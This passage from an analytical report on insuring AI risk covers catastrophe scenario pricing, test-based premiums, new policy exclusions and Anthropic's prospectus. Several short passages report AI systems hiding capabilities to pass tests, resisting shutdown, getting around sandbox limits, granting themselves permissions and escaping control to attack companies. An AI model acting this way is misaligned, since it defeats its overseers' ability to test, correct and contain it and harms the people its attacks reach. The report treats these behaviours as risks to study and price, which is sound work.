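| Limit | Customers find the maximum payout acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Law | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

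Jia and colleagues rate the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information as the worst problems. They call their ratings subjective. They also considered only risks to businesses, so they did not test whether anyone could insure a societal-scale loss.

The information gap is harmful even without a catastrophe. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss and the other half a 1.5% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. A price of $100,000 covers the average expected loss, but it is twice the expected loss of the safer customers, so they may leave. If they do, the insurer has to charge the rest $150,000, a problem known as adverse selection. In a survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance, Jia and colleagues found more demand for AI cover among companies that used generative AI heavily or had suffered severe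 failures. Some of that demand is harmless, since heavy users have more to insure, but the pattern is also consistent with adverse selection.

A policy limit partly solves the problem of the maximum possible loss. An AI system might cause $1 trillion in damage, but an insurer with a $10 million policy limit owes only $10 million. The insurer could still have to pay out on many such policies at once. Lowering the limit also makes the policy less useful to the customer, so it helps satisfy one of Berliner's criteria but makes another harder to satisfy.

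Insurers' data on loss frequency will probably improve for ordinary failures, such as invented facts and bad code, because these happen all the time, but it cannot improve in the same way for catastrophes. Insurers can still cover a risk that fails Berliner's test, as they do with satellites and nuclear plants, but they need something other than a long record of claims to set the price.

### Disasters on paper

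Until the 1990s, insurers priced hurricane coverage largely from past claims. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew caused about $15 billion of insured losses, far more than most insurers had thought possible, and several of them failed. Others turned to computer models that simulate thousands of storms, estimate the wind at each insured building and calculate the damage. These models can price a storm worse than any on record because they draw on meteorology and engineering. Nobody has an equivalent science of how AI systems fail, so insurers have to begin with scenarios.

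Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, has published several scenarios about technology. In *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, hackers damage 50 power generators and leave 15 American states and Washington, DC, without electricity. The economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version, and insurers pay $21–71 billion. In *Cloud Down* (2018), Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that a three-to-six-day failure at a leading cloud provider would cost American businesses $7–15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5–2.8 billion.

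An AI provider's failure could resemble the second scenario if its model merely became unavailable. Losses would be harder to estimate if the model kept working but made damaging decisions, because people might not notice for weeks. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to write AI scenarios that cover reliance on a few suppliers and unexpected interactions between agents, and they ask Lloyd's and financial regulators to commission these scenarios.

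An insurer can use a loss estimate to see which policies would pay, but it also needs a probability to set a premium. *Business Blackout* judged the attack in its scenario likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard. That judgment was an informed opinion about a deliberate act, since there was no series of similar attacks from which to calculate a rate.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a continuous process for estimating both numbers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, also co-wrote the proposal for an AI version of the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. The paper starts from what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen. A good scenario lets an insurer consider an event it would otherwise learn of only when it happened.

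The process has five steps:

1. Scenario writers describe one catastrophe in detail, including who acts, in what order, and where someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The organisers combine all these estimates into one figure for the expected loss.
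5. They publish the scenario and the figure, and the writers start on another catastrophe.

The loss model is one that insurers already use, called a compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, so the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. (The full model also includes small, continuous changes, which the process ignores.) For events that have happened, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, and ξ is their average cost. For imagined events, both come from the underwriters. The estimate then adds the two:

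expected yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

Suppose insurers have seen one $200 million AI loss in five years, an average of $40 million a year. Underwriters also estimate a 1 in 100 chance each year of a power grid failure costing $20 billion, which adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic costing $500 billion adds another $500 million. The total is $740 million a year, but an analyst who looks only at past claims would estimate $40 million. If an analyst informally accounts for a share π of the expected annual loss from the imagined events, λ × ξ, the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. An analyst who accounts for a quarter of that $700 million is still $525 million short.

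The organisers have to combine scenarios carefully. If one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion loss and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, they add $100 million and $1 billion to the expected loss, or $1.1 billion in total. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss would wrongly give about $25 billion. If two scenarios describe the same attack, adding them together would also count that attack twice.

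Much of the method's appeal is that it separates the writers from the underwriters. Writers may produce a frightening story because that is their job, and the underwriters can then give it a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they share the writers' fears, they will overestimate the risk. This error matters most in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to offset it, and it could lead a regulator to ban something harmless.

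Detailed stories can also mislead underwriters. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. Carpenter and colleagues want detail because it makes the damage easier to estimate and reveals opportunities to prevent it. Underwriters should therefore use the details to estimate the cost, then estimate the probability of the whole class of similar events.

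The main precedent is the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium in central Atlanta and the wind carries it about 10 kilometres. Insurers estimated what this would cost them, which is good evidence that they can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. But the Treasury did not ask them how likely the bomb was, so the exercise is no evidence that underwriters can estimate probabilities, which the new method needs just as much.

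The paper's formal results do not fill that gap. Carpenter and colleagues show that the process beats an analyst who doesn't speculate, but they assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero and that this analyst cannot make a better estimate of the imagined events. They admit that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". They have not yet tried the process on AI, and they suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

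The model also requires the average loss to be finite. If catastrophes ten times as large were only ten times as rare, each size would add the same amount to the expected loss and the sum would grow without limit, much as in Weitzman's theorem. An insurer can avoid this by setting a policy limit, but a government has to deal with the whole disaster.

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but one discovery could enable a series of attacks, and a failed power grid could bring down the banks. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could accommodate such links. They also warn that attackers, or an AI system with harmful goals, could learn from published scenarios, which is a reason to keep some private. No number of scenarios can show how much risk remains in events nobody has imagined. The process may be worth running mainly for the precautions it suggests, which can be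 useful even if the probability estimates are poor.

### Test results in place of claims

AI insurers could better estimate the probability of some failures by testing the systems. Trout and colleagues propose using scores from performance evaluations to set prices, much as cyber insurers can learn from hackers a company hires to attack its own network. Insurers would also adjust the price to reflect the customer's safeguards. According to Jia and colleagues, the reinsurer Munich Re already bases the price of some AI cover on the model's error rate.

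An insurer could turn a test score into an expected loss like this:

expected loss = uses per year × failures per use × share of failures that safeguards miss × average damage

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles a million refunds a year. In tests, it makes two serious mistakes per 10,000 refunds. Human reviewers catch three-quarters of these mistakes, and each one they miss costs $400. The insurer can then expect 200 mistakes a year, 50 of them missed, and an annual loss of $20,000.

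Tests can give insurers more current evidence about AI risk than past claims can. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, agents at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start, and last year's claims would come from much weaker systems. They therefore reject the industry's usual approach of offering a little cover, collecting claims data and gradually offering more. Jia and colleagues recommend something close to that approach, because it is how cyber insurance developed. Small policies are still a sensible way to learn how customers behave and how courts rule, but an insurer would be unwise to infer from a few years with few claims that the next model is safe.

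Tests provide little information about very rare failures. If a system completes n test runs without failing, an insurer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. After 3,000 perfect runs, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a year for a system used a million times a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million perfect runs.

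Testers can find rare failures faster by provoking them, but the resulting failure rate is hard to convert into a premium. To use the 29.2% attack rate from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an insurer would have to know how often customers put the model in a similar position, how often its usual safeguards would stop it, and how much damage an attack would do. A model that conceals what it can do might also pass the test and fail later, a problem Carpenter and colleagues raise about open-ended testing.

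Customers can also change their systems after an insurer has checked them. Tomo Asaka, a manager at the insurer Tokio Marine, writes in Jia and colleagues' study that there is no established way to certify an AI system and that it is hard to know when to assess one that keeps changing. Trout and colleagues favour repeated tests throughout the policy. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in tests being considered good enough, but the refund example does not depend on trusting him. Tests are already a reasonable basis for pricing common mistakes. For a catastrophe, they can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but estimates of the probability still depend largely on judgement.

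### Do financial markets already price transformative AI?

If underwriters and forecasters cannot agree on the odds, perhaps investors have already settled them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates should rise in both cases. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

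r = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

where θ is the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's model. With 1% for impatience, no risk of extinction, θ equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, it would be 11%. If they expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be about 13%.

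Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation, so they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. Anyone who disagreed could in principle profit by borrowing cheaply or betting against long-term bonds. The equivalent rate had risen to around 2.5% by 2025, but governments were also borrowing heavily, which would raise rates even without AI.

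Low interest rates are fair evidence against the idea that most investors expect an upheaval within a few years, but much weaker evidence about small risks. A 10% chance of extinction within the next 30 years would raise the yearly rate on a 30-year loan by only about 0.35 percentage points. Changes in inflation, government debt or central bank policy can easily hide a movement that small. So an insurer can't use interest rates to judge whether the researchers who give a 10% chance are right.

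AI might even push interest rates down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more, especially if they think most income will soon go to people who own shares and property. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 for *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Most people wouldn't expect an impressive new model to have either effect, which may be a reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI from bond prices.

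Investors who expect extinction also have trouble correcting a wrong price. Someone who bets against 30-year bonds benefits only if other investors come to expect extinction too, while there is still time to spend the profit. If they don't, the bet loses money every year until extinction.

A developer's share price reflects its possible profits, but it leaves out the part of a loss that would fall on everyone else, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

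No contract can put a meaningful price on the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay, collect or enforce a claim. An insurer could sell a policy against it for one dollar and never have to pay out, so the price would not indicate how likely extinction is.

People can bet on extinction if the person betting against it pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Caplan could have earned 1% elsewhere, he comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of extinction by then is below 43%. A market in such loans could in theory produce a more precise estimate of that chance, but a high interest rate might also reflect lenders' doubts that borrowers would repay.

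## What do insurance policies exclude and cover today?

An insurer that cannot price a risk can still sell a policy by adding an exclusion, a term that leaves that risk out of the coverage. Insurers excluded several unlikely events long before AI, and some of those events later caused the losses insurers had feared.

### Earlier exclusions

American insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary home and business policies in the late 1950s, when they pooled their money to cover the first commercial reactors separately. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Families who fled could not claim on their home policies, but the insurers' pool began paying their living expenses within days. It eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

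In the late 1990s, insurers worried that computers storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and all fail at once. Many insurers excluded injuries and damage caused by such errors. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered faults occurred on 1 January 2000. The bigger disputes were over the repair bills. GTE, a telephone company, tried to make its property insurers pay for its repairs, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2004.

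The SARS outbreak of 2003 emptied hotels in Asia, and the Mandarin Oriental chain collected $16 million from its insurers for lost business. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published an exclusion for losses from viruses and bacteria. In 2020 Covid-19 closed businesses across the United States, and more than 2,000 of them sued their insurers. The insurers won most of the cases that judges decided. The exclusion helped them, but many judges ruled for insurers even when the policy lacked it, because a closed restaurant had suffered no physical damage. In Britain, where some policies expressly covered outbreaks of disease near the business, the Supreme Court largely sided with the policyholders.

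An exclusion can also fail because its wording is outdated. In 2017 a cyberattack called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, which relied on their war exclusion. New Jersey courts held that the exclusion was about military action and did not apply to an attack on a drug company's computers. Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to use clearer wording, and since 31 March 2023 their cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. No large dispute seems to have tested the new clause yet, and an insurer that relied on it would have to show that a state was behind the attack.

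In each case insurers feared that one event would hit many customers at once, as they did when they withdrew terrorism cover after 2001. An exclusion is therefore better evidence of how large a loss insurers fear than of how likely they think it is. A harmless outcome also does not prove that an exclusion was unnecessary. For example, nobody knows what the date errors of 2000 would have caused without the repairs.

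### Silent cover

Most businesses still have policies whose wording predates modern AI. When a policy doesn't mention AI losses, any protection it gives against them is called silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The estimate leaves out uninsured AI risk.

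Whether silent cover pays depends on definitions that nobody wrote with AI in mind. National Law Review goes through the main policies. General liability insurance, the standard policy for injuries a business causes to outsiders, covers accidents, and an insurer might dispute whether harm from an AI system counts as an accident. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in professional services, and an insurer might argue that relying on a chatbot's answer involves no professional judgement. Many policies for discrimination lawsuits do not clearly cover decisions made by software.

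Some losses could fall under several policies, or none. Suppose a criminal imitates a chief executive's voice with AI and persuades an employee to transfer $2 million. The company could claim on its crime policy or its cyber policy, and shareholders might sue the directors for weak controls. National Law Review warns that each insurer may then argue that another policy should cover the loss.

Lawyers who act for policyholders are more optimistic. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many existing policies should cover AI harm, because much of it is a familiar kind of loss with a new cause, such as a crash involving a self-driving car. This argument is strong for physical injuries but weaker for losses caused by a model that gives thousands of customers bad advice unnoticed.

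Insurers dislike silent cover because they have charged nothing for it. They had the same problem with cyberattacks and responded by adding exclusions to ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance. They have begun to do the same with AI.

### The new AI exclusions

In January 2026, ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy.

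| Form | Part of the policy | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

A shop whose policy includes CG 40 48 would still be covered if its chatbot's advice injured a customer, but not if the chatbot defamed one. All three forms apply only to generative AI, so they should not affect software that only sorts or scores things, such as a fraud detector. Verisk told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that it was considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

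The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", for policies that protect directors and professionals. Jones Day reports that the exclusion's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Spam filters fit this definition, and since most office software now contains some AI, an insurer might try to use the exclusion to deny almost any claim.

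The words that connect the AI to the loss matter as much as the definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some exclusions remove only claims "for" a particular loss, while others remove every claim "arising out of" AI output. Many American courts read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, so the exclusion can apply even if the AI was not the main cause.

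Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer that a ladder can hold 150 kg, when its limit is 100 kg. A shop assistant then sells him the ladder without pointing out the warning label. The ladder collapses, and a jury awards him $400,000, attributing 60% to the chatbot's answer and 40% to the assistant's carelessness.

| Exclusion in the shop's policy | Chatbot's answer | Assistant's carelessness | Insurer pays |
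|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably covered | Covered | $400,000 |
| Claims "for" injury caused by AI output | Excluded | Probably covered | $160,000 |
| Claims "arising out of" AI output | Excluded | Probably excluded | $0 |

The customer would not have chosen the ladder without the chatbot's answer, so an insurer using the broad wording could argue that the whole injury arose out of AI. It might also refuse to pay for the shop's lawyers. Under the narrower wording, it would probably have to pay for them, because in most states an insurer must defend a lawsuit if any part of it might be covered.

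Suppose instead that the shop has no chatbot, but its website uses ordinary software to recommend ladders to people who have bought paint. ISO's forms should not apply, but an exclusion that used Berkley's definition might, even though the software had nothing to do with the assistant's mistake. Berkley wrote its exclusion for other kinds of policy, so this would happen only if a liability insurer copied the definition.

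The shop would have a good reply, because courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly, as Jones Day notes. A judge might also decide that the assistant's mistake was a separate cause. But courts have not yet decided what the AI exclusions mean, and a small business may accept a poor settlement rather than pay for a lawsuit.

### How widely insurers use them

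By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. American insurers file their wording state by state, so a few dozen insurers can account for thousands of filings. CSIS counts more than 60 that asked for AI exclusions in 2026, and one form from each of 60 insurers in 49 states would make 2,940 filings.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, cited by CSIS. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. American International Group (AIG) and Chubb, for instance, can use the ISO forms. AIG said it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so its filings may reveal little about its plans.

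Most current policies cover AI, according to CSIS, though it says exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as a "limited rollout", and nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain one. CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", since many businesses will not do what they cannot insure, but for now this is mostly a forecast.

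Insurers have a reason to act. American lawsuits over generative AI rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, a company that insures AI.

Insurance brokers are resisting AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, the world's largest, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. Brokers earn their living by finding cover, so their objection is unsurprising. But the threat could work, because an insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, at least until the second insurer suffers a large loss. Studer also conceded that AI agents create some new risks that brokers and insurers will have to work out together.

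### Older exclusions already remove most catastrophes

Bloomberg Law thinks businesses should worry more about exclusions that don't mention AI. An insurer can already use exclusions for data loss, professional services or breach of contract against an AI claim. Older exclusions also remove many of the most extreme scenarios. Trout likewise treats catastrophic risks as ones that insurance policies typically exclude. Wording varies, but the position of a typical American business is roughly this:

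| Scenario | Exclusion likely to apply | Insurance that might still pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon | Nuclear | Life insurance, workers' compensation |
| AI helps someone release an engineered virus | Virus and communicable disease | Life and health insurance |
| A state uses AI to cripple another country's computers | War and state-backed cyberattack | Cyber insurance, if the insurer cannot prove a state's role |
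| An AI error or attack shuts down the power grid for weeks | Failure of power, telecoms or other infrastructure | Property insurance, for damage such as a fire on the customer's own site |
| An AI system escapes control and breaks into companies | Often none, unless the policy excludes AI | Cyber insurance, up to the limit |
| AI replaces millions of workers | None needed, because business policies do not cover lost jobs | None |

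Forecasters most often expect a disaster to involve infrastructure failure. Cyber policies commonly cover failures of a customer's own network but exclude failures of public power or internet services. For example, a factory could claim for $5 million of production lost because hackers damaged its control system, but probably not if they had stopped production by shutting down the regional grid.

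Existing exclusions fit loss of control least well. War exclusions refer to states, armed forces and rebels, and an AI system acting on its own behalf is none of these. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a government, so a war exclusion would not have applied. If a similar attack hit thousands of companies at once, cyber insurers might owe money on all their policies. They therefore have a stronger reason to want a new exclusion for loss of control than for engineered viruses or power grid failures.

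The 2026 exclusions change little for most of the extreme scenarios, because older policy wording already excluded those losses. They will mainly affect smaller claims like the one about the ladder.

### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative cover explicitly insures AI losses on stated terms. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold it since 2018 and now insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. One of its policies covers a tool that screens mortgage applications, and Munich Re did its own evaluation of the tool. In June 2026 the British insurer CFC wrote AI into seven of its existing products.

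Several start-ups compete with them. Armilla, a Canadian company, insures against AI performing worse than expected. Its example is a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% at the start of the policy to 85% later. Testudo, a British company affiliated with Lloyd's, specialises in liability for generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, insures AI agents and has backing from the Lloyd's market. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic.

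CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25–50 million per customer. That would comfortably cover losses from a faulty mortgage tool, but it is at most a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay writers over pirated books.

The terms also leave gaps. Bloomberg Law found policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a company declared a model for customer service and later let it issue refunds, a mistaken refund might not be covered. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, so an insurer that read that exclusion literally could refuse most claims about the technology the policy was supposed to cover.

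Policies also define AI systems differently. One covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", while another allows for systems that have some autonomy and adapt after release. An AI agent that followed its instructions badly would probably meet both definitions. The first policy might not pay if the agent had adopted a goal that nobody gave it, which is the failure that worries safety researchers most.

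### How much cover developers have

The biggest AI developers buy the same general liability and cyber policies as other large companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model generated the harmful text. AI developers therefore need more liability cover than earlier internet firms did.

OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). That is far below $10 billion, Weil's figure for the maximum that existing policies would cover. The $300 million figure is unofficial and over a year old, and it predates the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made insurers more cautious or OpenAI keener to buy. With $300 million of insurance,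 the $50 billion developer in the Hand formula example and its insurers would together expect to lose $503,000 a year, barely more than the developer would expect to lose without insurance.

George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits if people think it is scarce, but published policy limits support his claim. Insurers keep each policy small because one fault could affect many customers at once, and they can't easily diversify that risk. They are much keener to insure data centres, which Aon calls the industry's biggest opportunity ever. An insurer may therefore compete to insure a data centre against fire but refuse to cover harm caused by the AI running in it.

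Without enough insurance, a developer has to rely on its own money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' funds for lawsuits, and that Anthropic used its own resources for part of its settlement with writers. Developers' contracts also limit how much business customers can recover from them. CSIS argues that this pushes the remaining losses onto those customers and then onto consumers. These limits do not bind anyone outside the contract, so a hospital that had never dealt with the developer could still sue for everything it lost.

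### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. The filing has 335 pages, 93 of which describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing for SpaceX, which went public in June, has more than 250 pages, 38 of which describe risks.

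Anthropic warns that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warns that models may resist being shut down, and that faults in one model could pass unnoticed into models it helps build. Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened, such as models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given", in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law.

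Anthropic says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes Anthropic calling the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving". Anthropic says it may be unable to buy some cover at a reasonable price, or at all. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports a similar warning about the limits of Anthropic's contractual protections.

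Anthropic has a strong legal reason to make these unusual admissions. If a registration statement misstates or omits an important fact, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size, which resembles the Hand formula. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. A 1% chance of an event that made the shares worthless would be an expected loss of $11 billion, so a careful lawyer would disclose it even if Anthropic's managers thought it improbable.

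A company has little to lose by including a warning that may protect it later, so the prospectus is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats AI alignment as a routine problem and plays down the danger. Its conditional wording is milder than Amodei's public estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. The statement about insurers is easier to believe, because brokers and the insurers' own limits support it.

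The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, does not vouch for any of this. The cover of the prospectus states that no regulator has approved the shares or judged the document's accuracy. SEC staff comment on drafts and can ask a company to explain a risk more fully. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic first submitted its draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before publishing. Outsiders cannot tell which warnings Anthropic added or changed after SEC comments.

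Disclosure also protects only investors. The State of AI, a website, observed before the filing that securities law rests on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. If a model disabled a power grid, the prospectus would help Anthropic defend itself against shareholders who claimed they had not been warned. It would not compensate the people who lost power, though they might use it in court as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the danger.

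Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and, despite the warnings, sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70–78. Trading began on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any public offering so far. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds that companies including Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

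Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the sale, so it could pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars with little or no insurance. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If a larger disaster bankrupted Anthropic, the victims would have to share what was left with its suppliers.

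## Does insurance make AI developers more careful?

Advocates of insurance expect it to prevent accidents as well as pay victims. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, take as their model the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752. An insurer that has to pay for fires has a reason to inspect houses, charge more for dangerous ones and refuse to cover the worst. An insurer of AI developers could do the same, and could also set safety standards and pay for research. All three writers run or advise a company that sells AI insurance. Economists have long objected that people tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard.

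### When insurance can reduce harm

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion for an accident, and a precaution costing $6 million a year would remove the danger. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose $10 million a year, so it takes the precaution. If it buys a policy that pays everything above the first $100 million, its own expected loss falls to $1 million a year, and the precaution no longer looks worthwhile. If the insurer can verify the precaution, it can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $9 million a year for a developer that takes it. The precaution then saves the developer $10 million a year again.

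Even this perfectly informed insurer only restores the level of care the developer would take without insurance. Insurance can make a developer more careful than that only if something else was already making it careless. Trout bases *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* on this point, listing the pressures that lead companies to take too little care and asking which of them an insurer could correct.

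| Why a developer may take too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| It cannot pay for the whole loss | Charge for part of the loss in advance, up to the policy limit |
| Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results | Fund research that helps all the developers it covers |
| Falling behind seems likelier to ruin the company than an accident does | Refuse to cover a reckless developer, whoever is winning the race |
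| One developer's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation | Hold all its customers to the same minimum |
| Founders are overconfident, and investors judge managers on the next quarter | Turn a remote loss into a bill that arrives every year |

Trout used to see developers' inability to pay as the main problem, but he changed his mind. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability and property cover, and the largest technology companies own far more than that. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments makes his argument stronger now than when he wrote it. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and another $20 billion would make little difference.

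He sees the most room for improvement in preventing rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A developer whose chatbot invents facts loses customers, so it already has a commercial reason to fix the problem. It gains much less from preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought its product. One of his examples, which he wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

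Even for these catastrophes, Trout expects insurers to enforce a minimum level of safety, not the ideal one. Ideally, a developer would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. An insurer stops requiring precautions sooner, because it pays only for harm that its customer is legally liable for, and only up to the policy limit. An accurate premium also wouldn't slow a developer that expects to win an enormous market by moving fast, because it would leave the choice between speed and safety unchanged. But an insurer can require certain precautions before it sells any cover, and if every developer faces the same requirement, none falls behind its competitors by complying.

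Whether insurers make this effort depends on the market. Trout finds that they do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, and people in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones. An insurer without competitors also has more reason to fund research, because nobody can use the results to undercut it.

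The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), which collects outside authors' comments on a California policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. A developer that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure. Trout adds that the liability should be clear and strict. If a developer can avoid liability by hiding evidence of carelessness, its insurer may find it cheaper to help hide the evidence than to make the system safer.

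### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

Trout and colleagues offer electricity as a precedent. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with its new hazards, and the laboratory's engineers tested products and wrote safety standards. This is good evidence that competing insurers can pay for safety work they all need, but weaker evidence that they reduced fires, because wiring codes and products improved over the same decades and there is no comparable country without the laboratory. Electrical engineers could also burn cable samples as often as they liked, whereas nobody can run repeated tests of a loss of control over advanced AI.

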